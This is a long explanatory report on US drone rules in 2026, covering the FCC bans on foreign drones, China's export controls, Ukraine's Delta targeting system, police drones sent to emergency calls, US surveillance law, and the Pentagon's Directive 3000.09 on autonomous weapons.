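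The first two exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027. On 21 July 2026 the FCC (2026) extended them to 1 January 2028 and removed the end date for Conditional Approvals. These changes help companies that are already exempt, but the Blue UAS exemption now has about 13 months left, and a factory takes years to pay for itself.

Enforcing the list requires finding out who actually made a drone. In July the FCC began its first case to revoke a drone company's authorisations, accusing Odyssey Robot of falsely claiming to manufacture in the United States. The same month it proposed to stop imports and sales of older equipment from nine companies, including the farm-drone maker XAG, according to Rupprecht Law. Another of the nine, Xtra, sells action cameras that are believed to be rebranded DJI products, according to the law firm Akin. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the FCC's chairman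 had circulated a draft order to close a perceived loophole involving components.

Because the Covered List concerns foreign production and section 848 concerns a few hostile countries, the two rules can have opposite results. The Army may buy a Ukrainian drone that contains no prohibited parts, as it has through Drone Dominance, but a new Ukrainian model can't go on sale to a sheriff without an exemption. The sheriff can buy an old DJI model that the Army is barred from buying.

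The table shows the rules for a Chinese-made drone that had FCC authorisation before the December 2025 listing.

| Buyer | May it buy the drone? | May it fly one it already owns? | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | No, without a waiver or exception | No, without a waiver or exception | Section 848 |
| Military contractor | Yes, but not for use on a Pentagon contract | Yes, on other work | Section 817 |
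| Other federal agency | No, without a waiver or exception | No, without a waiver or exception | American Security Drone Act |
| State or local agency, with federal money | No, without a waiver | Not at federal expense | American Security Drone Act |
| State or local agency, with its own money | Yes, unless its state forbids it | Yes, unless its state forbids it | State law |
| Farmer, company or hobbyist | Yes | Yes | Covered List, which affects only new models |

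### The proposed "military-grade" ban

Also on 21 July, the FCC (2026) proposed to stop the import and sale of foreign-made drones that it considers "military-grade", including models it authorised years ago. The proposal could change the answers in the last two rows. A drone or component would count as military-grade if it met any one of seven descriptions.

| Type | The FCC's concern | Civilian users |
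|---|---|---|
| Takeoff weight of 55 lb (25 kg) or more | Can carry weapons or heavy sensors a long way | Freight and large farm drones |
| Able to spray pesticides and similar substances | Chemical or biological attack | Farmers |
| Thermal imaging | Night operations, covert surveillance and targeting | Search and rescue, firefighters, building inspectors |
| LiDAR, which measures distance with a laser | Mapping terrain, finding structures under trees | Surveyors and foresters |
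| Docking stations | Continuous surveillance, launching swarms | Police forces and industrial sites |
| Designed to carry defence equipment | Precision strikes and electronic warfare | Few |
| Swarming | Overwhelming air defences | Light shows |

The ban would not cover American-made drones, anything exempt from the Covered List, or imports for the federal government. Owners could keep using what they have. The proposal rules out restricting features retroactively, although Timm (2026) worries in *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* that this might happen. Replacing a broken part could be harder because the ban would extend to military-grade components. A fire service might be allowed to fly its drone but unable to buy a new thermal camera for it.

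Sales would stop 180 days after the final decision appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. When the FCC banned sales of other listed equipment in June, it allowed only ten days, because a long delay would encourage importers to rush shipments in. It chose a longer period for drones because the ban would affect so much equipment. The longer period would help buyers, but it would also give importers six months to bring in more drones.

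The FCC had apparently not made a final decision by early December 2026. Comments closed on 2 September. *Drone Light Show Industry Urges FCC Not to Classify Its Equipment as 'Military-Grade'* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that light-show companies were still lobbying officials in October, and Timm's article, published on 1 December, still describes the rules as proposed. If the FCC adopted them now and kept the 180 days, sales would end in June 2027 at the earliest.

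### One thermal drone, three buyers

Suppose an Army unit, a city police force and a farmer all want a DJI drone with a thermal camera. DJI offers an older model, which the FCC authorised in 2023, and a new one that it launched in 2026.

The Army unit can have neither, because Section 848 forbids it to buy or fly a Chinese drone of any age, even if the FCC has authorised it. Unless the unit needs the drone for something like counter-drone training, it will have to choose an American model such as the Skydio X10D.

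The police force wants to pay with a federal grant, but since 22 December 2025 it has needed a waiver to buy the older model that way. It could use the city's own money instead, if the state allows it and the grant doesn't then pay for flying the drone. In Florida, the force couldn't use the drone even if a local business donated it. The new model has no FCC authorisation, so no dealer can legally import it or sell it to the force, whoever pays and even if the agency that awarded the grant issues a waiver.

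The farmer has the most freedom. She can buy the older model and use it to look for lost cattle or leaking irrigation pipes. The new model is unavailable to her, as it is to the police. If she were paying with a federal farm grant, she would face the same limit on the older model as the police do.

If the FCC adopts its proposal, the older model will also go off the market, because it has a thermal camera. The police force and the farmer could keep flying one they bought before the deadline. The Army unit's position wouldn't change.

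### Evidence for the security risks

The agencies behind the December listing gave reasons including unauthorised surveillance, theft of sensitive data and weaknesses in the supply chain. Officials and members of Congress also worry that a foreign manufacturer could disable American drones remotely. The evidence for these risks varies a lot in quality.

A drone's camera may record the layout of a power station, and a police drone's flight log shows where officers have flown it. If the pilot's app sends any of this data to a Chinese manufacturer, China's government could demand it under a 2017 law that requires Chinese companies to assist the country's intelligence services. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned operators of critical infrastructure about this risk in January 2024. In *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, Schiller and colleagues (2023) reported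 16 vulnerabilities in DJI drones and showed that the drones broadcast the pilot's position without encryption. Anyone nearby with the right receiver could exploit that broadcast, so we can infer little from it about what data reaches the Chinese government.

No public evidence shows that China's government has obtained data from American users' DJI drones, and the FCC's July proposal describes no such case. In the proposal, the FCC accepts the other agencies' judgment and gives it "particular weight", as FCC rules require.

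In August 2026 a federal appeals court sent DJI's challenge to the military-company list back to a lower court. *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026) quotes the ruling, which found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's view that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. DJI called this a step towards correcting an unjustified label. However, Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that the company stays on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence for the first time. Nobody outside the government can yet judge how strong that evidence is. The case concerns DJI's ties to the military, not whether its drones leak data. DJI is challenging the FCC's import ban in a separate lawsuit, which it filed in February.

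DJI has had the technical means to stop its drones from flying. For years its software prevented American customers from taking off near airports and other restricted sites, until the company replaced the block with a warning in January 2025. DJI could presumably restore the block through a software update and extend it to a whole country. It is not known to have done this to American users as a hostile act. Ukraine has relied on DJI's Mavic drones through years of war against a country friendly to China, and they have kept flying, though Ukrainian soldiers often alter the software first. An attack of this kind would also work only once, since every foreign customer would then look for another supplier, but a government planning for war over Taiwan might still worry about it.

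Dependence on Chinese suppliers is the best documented of the risks. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, after it sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to ration customers to one battery per drone while it found others. A ban on selling complete Chinese drones would not have prevented this, because Skydio's drones were American and only the supply of a component was cut off. The remedy is to find other sources of batteries, motors and magnets, which takes much longer than changing the rules on which drones buyers may use.

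### China's export controls

China restricts its own exports of drones and drone parts. Since September 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell certain high-performance drones abroad, along with some engines, thermal cameras, lasers, radars and radio equipment. A year later China revised the controls and prohibited the export of any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military use. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export several rare-earth metals and magnets containing them. Small motors depend on strong magnets, so this could affect even drone makers who have never bought a complete drone from China.

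The controls have not kept Chinese parts out of the war in Ukraine, where both armies use millions of them. An ordinary motor or flight controller may fall below the thresholds, and an exporter can sell to a trading company in a third country without asking many questions. But the licences let China decide whose orders go through quickly. President Zelensky complained in May 2025 that China was selling Mavic drones to Russia but no longer to Ukraine. China says it strictly controls such exports and does not arm either side.

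American buyers could therefore lose their supply of thermal drones, because the FCC may forbid the sale of Chinese models and China may refuse export licences for the thermal cameras that American companies want for replacements. In arguing for the ban, the FCC assumes that domestic producers will fill the gap. Roblin's account of Drone Dominance, in which parts shortages delayed deliveries even for favoured military suppliers, suggests that this could take years.

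### Costs and objections

The FCC expects the "military-grade" ban to do little economic harm. It argues that most individual drone operators fly for recreation and are unlikely to want such drones, and that American companies are better established at the expensive end of the market. The first point is weak evidence because a ban on thermal cameras, LiDAR and crop sprayers affects professionals by design, however many hobbyists there are.

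The FCC also predicts that the loss of foreign drones would bring "substantial investment" in American production. The two predictions seem to conflict. If foreign drones have only a small share of this market, removing them won't create much new demand. Enough demand to pay for new factories would mean that many buyers now prefer foreign drones and would have to give them up.

The FCC cites the more than $4 billion that has gone to US drone companies since the December listing as evidence of the listing's benefits so far. The examples in its proposal include $600 million for Zipline, which delivers parcels, and a factory where Anduril builds combat drones. Both companies had good prospects without the Covered List, and neither makes a substitute for a firefighter's thermal quadcopter or a farmer's spraying drone. Some of the other investments do look relevant. Skydio has committed $3.5 billion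 to expanding its American manufacturing, and BRINC, which makes drones for emergency services, is opening a larger factory in Seattle.

Users mainly object that the seven descriptions cover ordinary tools. Timm, who has flown drones professionally, calls thermal imaging one of the most effective tools for search and rescue, police work and fire operations. He compares the FCC's approach to laws that define an "assault weapon" by a list of features. The comparison is partly fair. A thermal camera can find a soldier at night as well as a lost child, but its usefulness to an army isn't evidence that it sends data to China. A drone's capabilities would be just as dangerous if it were American-made, and foreign control of its software would be a concern even if it had no thermal camera. The FCC answers that foreign control is the basic risk and that military capability makes it worse. That position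 is coherent, but the FCC asked the public whether military-grade drones pose especially acute risks rather than presenting evidence that they do.

DJI has more than half of the American commercial drone market, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026), which also repeats the company's claim that it contributed $515 million to US agriculture in 2023. DJI has an interest in that second figure, and farmers would keep part of the benefit if they bought other drones. The market share is better evidence of what a ban would disrupt, because buyers have had other choices for years and most have kept choosing DJI.

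Almost all the public comments opposed the ban. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* found sheriffs and farmers among the objectors. The percentage is weak evidence of wider opinion, because people who are content with a proposal seldom comment on it, and DroneXL's *FCC Drone Deadline Is Tomorrow. Fewer Than 3,000 Comments Are In* (2026) put the number of comments at well under 1 per cent of the country's nearly half a million licensed drone pilots. TechRadar also reported that Skydio, DJI's main American rival, would not fully endorse the ban, which is more telling because Skydio has more to gain than almost anyone from losing its Chinese competition.

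Three organisations asked for more time to collect evidence. A trade association for oil refiners wanted to find out which of its members' drones would be affected. DRONERESPONDERS, which represents public-safety drone teams, asked for 28 more days, partly because many emergency staff are unavailable in late summer, and the Commercial Drone Alliance supported it. The FCC refused all three on 28 August in *Prohibiting the Importation and Marketing of Certain Foreign-Produced Military-Grade UAS* (2026), saying that national security required speed. Three months after the deadline it had apparently still not ruled, so the extra four weeks would not have delayed a ruling, and they might have produced the cost figures that the FCC had "strongly" encouraged people to send.

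The case for banning Chinese drones is much stronger for the Army than for farmers. A military drone carries more sensitive data, an enemy would gain more by disabling it, and the Pentagon can afford the alternative. Police forces fall in between. A force that films a chemical plant or protects a visiting president has good reason to avoid a Chinese drone, but one that photographs car accidents could manage the risk by keeping the drone off the internet. The grant rule treats both forces alike, though a force with enough money of its own can still buy a Chinese drone unless its state bans them.

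### Ukraine and Europe

Ukraine, by contrast, worries more about shortages than spying because it needs drones immediately and in huge numbers. Its soldiers fly Chinese aircraft and alter the software to deal with the security problem. Its manufacturers have been moving production of motors, radios and other parts to Ukraine where they can. A ban like section 848 would have deprived the country of most of its small drones in the first years of the war.

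In November 2026, Germany followed the United States in restricting Chinese-made drones in its armed forces. *Germany bans Dji drones at military bases immediately* (Carter, 2026) reports that Germany barred DJI and other Chinese-made drones from bases and training grounds, and that units had to withdraw even drones they had approval to use. As Carter describes it, the order covers military sites and would not stop a German farmer or fire brigade from buying the same drones.

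## Drone surveillance on the battlefield and at home

A police force that may lawfully buy a drone still has to decide when to launch it, who will watch the video and how long to keep the recording. Armies make the same decisions on a much larger scale, sometimes with drones from the same manufacturer. The software that finds a truck on a battlefield works much like software that finds a car in a city.

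### How video becomes intelligence

Drones record far more than people can watch. In March 2026 Ukraine gave allied governments and defence companies access to more than two million hours of combat footage, according to Ritters (2026) in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab*. One person watching eight hours a day would need almost 700 years to see it all.

On a surveillance drone, as on an attack drone, detection software draws labelled boxes around possible vehicles. Tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that 300 detections over ten seconds become one truck driving north at 40 km/h.

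Following the truck from one drone's camera to another's is harder, because the software has to work out where the truck is on the ground. It can estimate this from the drone's position, height and camera angle. If a drone is 300 m up and its camera points 45 degrees downwards, the centre of the picture is 300 m ahead. An error of one degree in the camera angle moves that point by about 10 m. The software could then count one truck as two when a second drone reports it, or count two parked trucks as one.

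Other sensors can settle some of these doubts. A radio specialist may recognise a jammer's signal coming from what looks like an ordinary truck on video. Combining evidence from different sensors about one object is called data fusion. The software then alerts a person, usually because something has appeared in an area they asked to monitor or is of a type they asked to hear about.

### Delta

Ukraine's version of this process runs on Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. The defence ministry took it over in 2023. Soldiers open it in a web browser or on a phone, and it now includes Vezha, a program for live drone video, and Avengers, which searches the video for military equipment. Delta also takes in satellite images, reports that civilians send through a chatbot, and detections from the Zvook microphone network, which usually appear within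 12 seconds.

Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, by a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American mission supporting Ukraine, describes how a sighting moves through the system. An operator has 30 video feeds on the screen, and an alert flashes beside another crew's feed because Avengers has detected a probable vehicle in it. A person checks the picture, classifies the object as precisely as the evidence allows, and publishes it to a shared map layer. The entry includes the coordinates, the time, the image and the name of whoever reported it, so a strike crew can message that person to ask whether the vehicle has moved. In American units, the same report often goes up to a headquarters and back down, and soldiers retype the coordinates from one program into another.

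In 2025 the ministry reported that Avengers could find about 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in a video and took 2.2 seconds to detect each item, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*. A truck travelling at 60 km/h covers 37 m in that time, so the software is fast enough for mapping. But it misses about three items in ten, so a road with no marks on the map may still have enemy equipment on it. The two figures also don't include the rate of false alerts.

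People still did most of the reporting in 2024. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* says troops added more than 600,000 enemy objects to Delta each month, while the Avengers software detected about 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, or roughly 52,000 a month. The two counts may overlap, and the software probably does a larger share of the reporting now.

CSIS found in its interviews that software also influences what people look at, by ranking feeds that show combat or large troop movements above feeds of relatively empty fields. This ranking is a sensible use of scarce attention, but it could help an enemy who moves in small groups through quiet areas.

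Delta accepts video from commercial as well as military drones. Ukraine has linked it to drones made by Skydio, which also supplies many police forces. According to Shephard Media's *Skydio launches AI-powered X10D small reconnaissance UAV*, Ukraine has flown an earlier Skydio model since 2022, and the newer X10D can follow a person and give the coordinates of whatever is in its crosshairs. Police in Miami Beach, Florida, fly the X10, the sister model of the US Army's X10D.

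Other armies want similar software. In November 2026 Germany agreed to become the first foreign user of Delta, but without access to Ukraine's combat data, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Takes Its Battlefield-Tested DELTA System Global*. Russia is building its own equivalent, called Svod.

### When watching becomes targeting

Delta records a truck the same way whether a commander wants to avoid, count or destroy it. Surveillance becomes targeting when someone uses that record to choose what to attack, which can happen very quickly. Ukrainian commanders set priorities and restrictions in advance and often allow the unit responsible for an area to attack without asking a distant headquarters. In the Modern War Institute example, the local commander had delegated that authority before the alert appeared.

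The person who confirms that an object is a howitzer may be the last to examine the picture closely before a crew launches a drone, even though that person is not ordering an attack. If the crew then chooses that howitzer, people have still selected the target, but the software would be selecting the targets if the unit let it publish its own detections and assign a drone to each one.

Delta never deletes data, which helps analysts trace where a vehicle has been but also means crews should check the time of a sighting before acting on it.

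### Drones that answer emergency calls

Police in Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in October 2018, a practice American police call "drone as first responder". Many US police forces already carried drones in patrol cars for searches and crime scenes. A first-responder drone instead waits at a fixed site, and a remote pilot usually flies it.

CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from a US centre that evaluates police technology, describes how most programmes work. Staff listen to 911 calls or watch the dispatch system to decide which calls suit a drone. A pilot launches the drone from a roof or from a docking station, which houses and recharges it between flights. Someone then watches the live video and tells officers what to expect. A thermal camera can find a person in the dark, and some drones can deliver a defibrillator or a drug that reverses opioid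 overdoses.

Some drones can launch without a pilot. Miami Beach police are testing a system that sends a drone when an officer requests backup at a traffic stop. The officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and the drone takes off and flies there by itself. Gunshot detectors can also trigger a launch.

Police forces can add other software to the video. A plate reader converts license plates to text, which police can check against a list of stolen vehicles. Face recognition can identify people, but it needs a sharp picture of the face, which an overhead camera often can't get. Police in Montgomery County, Maryland, have a policy of not using face recognition or audio recording on their drones, but any force that keeps sharp enough video could run face recognition on it later.

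The number of drone-as-first-responder programmes may soon grow quickly. *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (Lipton, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 public-safety agencies had received the federal waivers needed to automate drone flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sped up the process in April 2025, and issued more waivers in the next ten months than in the previous seven years. A waiver only permits a programme, and many agencies may not have started one. In July 2026 the FAA sent a final rule on routine flights beyond the pilot's sight for White House review, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026).

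### Results from police programmes

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, ran what his university calls the first randomised trial of drones used as first responders, in Montgomery County. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* gives results for 652 flights between December 2025 and April 2026. Drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers. When both went, the drone arrived first about 74 per cent of the time.

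Part of that lead comes from the pilots listening to 911 calls live, which lets them launch before a dispatcher has processed the call. Almost half the drones arrived before anyone had dispatched an officer. Patrol officers can listen to the same calls if their force pays for it, so a force could probably save some of those minutes without a drone.

In 19.5 per cent of the flights, pilots decided that no officer needed to attend. That is about 127 visits avoided in five months, or fewer than one a day, and the figure counts the pilots' decisions whether or not they were right. Response times also improved on calls that involved no drone, which the university takes as a sign that the drones were relieving patrol officers. So few avoided visits could hardly have had that effect across a whole county. The drones may also have shortened other visits, or something else may have improved response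 times.

Other results are harder to interpret. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a study in the medical journal *Resuscitation* in which drones arrived about two minutes before emergency responders. The Marshall Project (2023) compared Chula Vista's drone response times with those of officers in other cities, but this comparison does not separate the effect of drones from differences between cities and kinds of call.

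| Source | Programme | Drone arrival | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of South Carolina | Montgomery County, 2025–26 | Median 4.6 minutes | Patrol officers in a randomised trial, 12.3 minutes |
| ASIS International | Study in *Resuscitation* | Median 3 min 49 s; first at 90% of incidents | Emergency responders, 5 min 51 s |
| CJTTEC | Brookhaven, Georgia, 2024 | Average 70 seconds; first at 72% of calls | No comparison group |
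| The Marshall Project | Chula Vista, to 2023 | Average under 2 minutes | Officers elsewhere, over 20 minutes in 14 of 15 departments |

Drones very probably arrive sooner, but it is much less clear whether they help police solve crimes. CLJC, which reviewed the evidence for a police oversight board in Berkeley, California, found no study showing that drones reduce crime. It also cited San Francisco figures in which clearance rates rose by 10 percentage points for crimes where police often used drones, and by 67.3 points for a control group. A 67-point rise is so large that it seems more likely to reflect a change in recording or a very small sample than better detective work, so the figures are poor evidence for or against drones.

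San Francisco police planned a trial of sending drones to low-priority calls, which Coles (2026) registered as *Trial Phoenix*. In one district, pilots would flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone to each eligible call. The researchers would compare how long calls waited, how long they took to clear and how they ended, and would also compare them with calls in a second district. The trial period was due to end on 31 August 2026. One weakness is that pilots might be tempted to flip the coin again when a call sounds interesting. Having a computer assign the calls would prevent this.

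### One operator, many places

A helicopter crew generally sees what its camera films, but an automated drone can launch, fly and record without one person's full attention, so it may film things that no operator sees.

The rules for Montgomery County's trial required a pilot on a rooftop to keep the police drone in sight. If a second person operates the camera, the force uses 16 staff hours to keep a drone in the air for three hours of an eight-hour shift. A docking station and permission to fly out of sight would halve the staff. If one operator supervised several docked drones, each flying for half the shift and charging for the other half, eight staff hours would provide four flight hours per drone.

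| Arrangement | Flight hours per shift | Flight hours per staff hour | Staff time per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, one drone | 3 | 0.19 | More than enough to watch it all |
| One person, one docked drone | 3 | 0.38 | More than enough to watch it all |
| One person, 5 docked drones | 20 | 2.5 | 24 minutes |
| One person, 15 docked drones | 60 | 7.5 | 8 minutes |

Fleets of this size are at least plausible. *FleetScape* (2026) tested experienced pilots supervising 5, 10 and 15 drones through a mixed-reality display. The pilots watched for lost satellite signals and possible collisions, which is a different job from noticing what happens in 15 videos. An operator who watches one video at a time can give each of the 15 an average of at most four minutes per hour, so software has to do most of the watching.

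Recording affects privacy more than live viewing does. A police force that flies its drones for a combined 60 hours a day and keeps the video for 30 days has 1,800 hours in storage. An officer would need 225 eight-hour shifts to watch it all, but software could search it for every white van near a certain address, even if the officer suspected no one when the drones flew. Keeping video for seven days would leave 420 hours to search, and keeping it for a year would leave 21,900. The retention period therefore affects privacy about as much as the number of flights does.

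### American law on watching from the air

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a judge's warrant to search. Looking down from an aircraft often doesn't count as a search. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers flew a plane over a fenced garden at 1,000 feet (300 m) and saw marijuana plants. The Supreme Court held that they needed no warrant, because anyone flying past could have seen the plants. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it reached the same result for a helicopter at 400 feet (120 m). In her deciding opinion, Justice O'Connor asked whether the public flew at that height often enough that the owner couldn't reasonably expect privacy. Under this test, people may lose protection as more of their neighbours fly drones.

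The sensor a drone carries can affect whether its surveillance legally counts as a search. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), officers on the street pointed a thermal imager at a house to look for heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. The Court called this a search because the device revealed details of the inside of a home and was not in general public use. Farmers can now buy drones with thermal cameras, so courts may have to decide whether the technology is now in general public use. Because the ruling concerned a home, it gives much less protection to someone hiding in a field.

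The length of police surveillance also matters. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of a person's phone-location records was a search, largely because the records revealed so much about the person's life. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to aircraft in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). The case concerned a company that flew piloted planes over Baltimore in daylight for the police in 2020, photographing about 90 per cent of the city for up to 12 hours a day. The police kept the images for 45 days. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene back to a house, then use street cameras and plate readers to identify the person.

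The court ruled by eight votes to seven that using these images was a search and that the programme was unconstitutional without a warrant. It distinguished this from short flights like the one in *Ciraolo*. The decision binds federal courts in five states, including Maryland, where Montgomery County is. Flying a drone to one burglary and back is probably permitted without a warrant. Fifteen drones that record a city all day and store the video are much more like Baltimore's planes, although courts would have to decide how much coverage is too much.

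More than a dozen states generally require a warrant before police use a drone to gather evidence. Florida's 2013 law makes exceptions for imminent danger to life and searches for missing people, among other things. Illinois also generally requires police to delete drone recordings within 30 days unless they may be evidence of a crime. Since many 911 calls fall under the emergency exceptions, these laws restrict patrols and planned investigations more than drone flights responding to those calls. In 2024 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the state constitution requires officers to get a warrant before using a zoom lens to photograph the area around a home from an aircraft.

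California relies more on local politics to regulate police drones. A 2021 law requires an elected body to approve police use of "military equipment", which includes drones. *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (CalMatters, 2026) reports that the hearings have become heated, partly because police want to use drones on everyday patrols as well as in emergencies.

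French police need official permission for drone surveillance, even for flights that an American court wouldn't consider a search. In May 2020, France's highest administrative court ordered Paris police to stop monitoring the lockdown with drones, because the cameras could identify people and no legal rules governed the data. A 2022 law then allowed police drones for listed purposes, with authorisation from a prefect, the central government's local representative, who is less independent than a judge. The authorisation must limit the area and time. The law bans sound recording, face recognition on the drone and automatic links to other databases, and it generally limits storage to seven days.

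### The dispute over police drones

Supporters argue that drones give short-staffed police forces information when they need it most. In New Orleans, the average police response time rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023, according to CJTTEC. Seeing a scene early can also prevent violence. Government Technology described a Chula Vista case in which a drone showed that a man's reported gun was a novelty cigarette lighter, so officers could approach him knowing this.

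Critics reply that a camera can't stop an assault or take a statement, and that a few good outcomes don't show how often drones prevent officers from using force. A blurred picture might also lead officers to mistake a phone for a gun. These are fair objections to the claim that drones reduce violence, but not to sending a drone when the alternative is waiting two hours for any information. The case for drones is strongest for dangerous emergencies and weakest for minor calls where getting a picture ten minutes earlier would change nothing.

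Civil-liberties objections mainly concern the people a drone films on the way and what police will do with the technology once they have it. In July 2026 Minneapolis's city council rejected a free 75-day Skydio trial on a 6–6 vote, after residents submitted 165 pages of testimony. Their concerns included past police abuses and the company's ties to the Israeli military and to immigration enforcement, according to sUAS News' *'Eyes in the sky'* (2026). A trial can also be hard to end once a police force has reorganised its work around it.

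Police departments answer that openness and clear limits can prevent abuse. Montgomery County publishes the flight path for each call and has promised not to use drones for patrols or passive surveillance. Texas requires public reports on drone use every two years, according to *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* in Police Chief Magazine. These measures help residents check where drones have flown, but flight logs don't record who later searches the video. A department can also withdraw a promise more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. Short retention periods and a log of every search would better address concerns about abuse without delaying drones' response to calls.

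### Why rules on weapons leave these questions open

Rules on autonomous weapons concern who or what decides to use force. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed aircraft, however autonomous they are. International humanitarian law governs armed conflict, so it doesn't cover a drone that films a suburban street. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, an American AI company, objected separately to fully autonomous weapons and to mass surveillance of Americans.

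Human control is also a weaker safeguard for surveillance than for weapons. A person who must approve each attack has a chance to prevent a wrongful death. But officers could launch a drone by hand at every political protest for a year, watch all the video themselves and write down who attended. People would have made every decision, and the result would still be a list of citizens' political activities. A drone that launched itself in response to a house fire and deleted its video the next day would threaten privacy much less, even though it would be far more autonomous.

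## What national policies require of human judgment

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains the most detailed public rules on how much of an attack people may leave to software. It covers armed systems from design to use in combat. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", although a Defense Department official incorrectly said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

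### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Pentagon requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it has never defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. Vague wording is reasonable for a rule that covers both a ship's gun with seconds to stop a missile and a drone that might search for trucks for an hour. However, it also makes it very hard for an outsider to say that any particular weapon breaks the rule.

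Other parts of the directive are more precise. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from an operator. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it must break off. The controls must also show operators what the weapon is doing and how to switch its functions on and off.

Testers have to try each weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The requirement also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so a cheap FPV drone with terminal guidance needs the same kinds of tests as an expensive missile. The exclusion for hand-guided munitions lists wire-guided ones as an example, so it presumably covers a piloted fibre-optic drone.

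After a weapon's first operational tests, developers must test any changes to make sure they haven't weakened its safety features. This will be difficult for small drones if companies retrain the drones' recognition models every night, as Metz told the Senate they might. The directive allows automated tests and simulation, which are probably the only way to keep up. It also requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended, so a ban on frequent updates would defeat part of the directive's purpose.

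### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the forces can use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows human judgment, that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

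The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive ones from this senior review. The defensive exemptions apply only to attacks on "materiel", meaning equipment.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that finishes an attack on a truck its pilot marked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | It defends a base against equipment |
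| Supervised gun that shoots at soldiers approaching the same base | Yes | Its targets are people |
| Supervised drone that searches a road for trucks | Yes | It isn't defending anything nearby |
| Unsupervised jammer that disrupts enemy drones | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and must still allow for human judgment.

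The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Testing is still required under a waiver, but the senior officials don't check the results.

Nobody outside the government knows how the review works in practice. Before the 2023 rewrite of the directive, FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process, citing Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the rewrite. Afterwards, officials would not tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review or would have to. According to Just Security, the directive most naturally means that the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapons. But the directive sets out how officials can approve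 such weapons, and the Pentagon's silence is poor evidence that they haven't.

Breaking Defense reported that the rewritten Pentagon directive set no major new limits and grew from 15 pages to 24 mostly by adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise developers. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

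### The tanks that scattered

Whether a drone needs the senior review often depends on whether an operator selected its target. A good test is Just Security's example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation selected by an operator. By the time the swarm arrives 20 minutes later, the tanks have split up to hide, and the question is whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

The argument for allowing it is that the operator chose these tanks, and they are still the same tanks after driving into a wood. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank the targets in a group that an operator has selected, and the Pentagon's examples of a specific target group include "a particular formation of enemy tanks". The directive doesn't require certainty. A missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that its sensor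 will find only the selected targets. A commander could argue that sending the swarm to a small area does the same.

The argument against is that the drones can recognise tanks but not these particular tanks, and under the directive a model of tank is not a specific target group. The swarm might find a tank from another enemy unit, one whose crew is surrendering, or one that friendly troops have captured. Just Security says that hunting single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment. If the swarm then attacked unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

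The strength of each argument depends on how far the tanks could have moved. At 20 km/h, a tank could be anywhere within 6.7 km after 20 minutes, an area of about 140 km². After two minutes, the area is only 1.4 km² and is much less likely to contain somebody else's tank. If the larger area holds the formation's ten tanks and five others, and the drones are equally likely to attack any of them, a third of the attacks would be on tanks that nobody selected.

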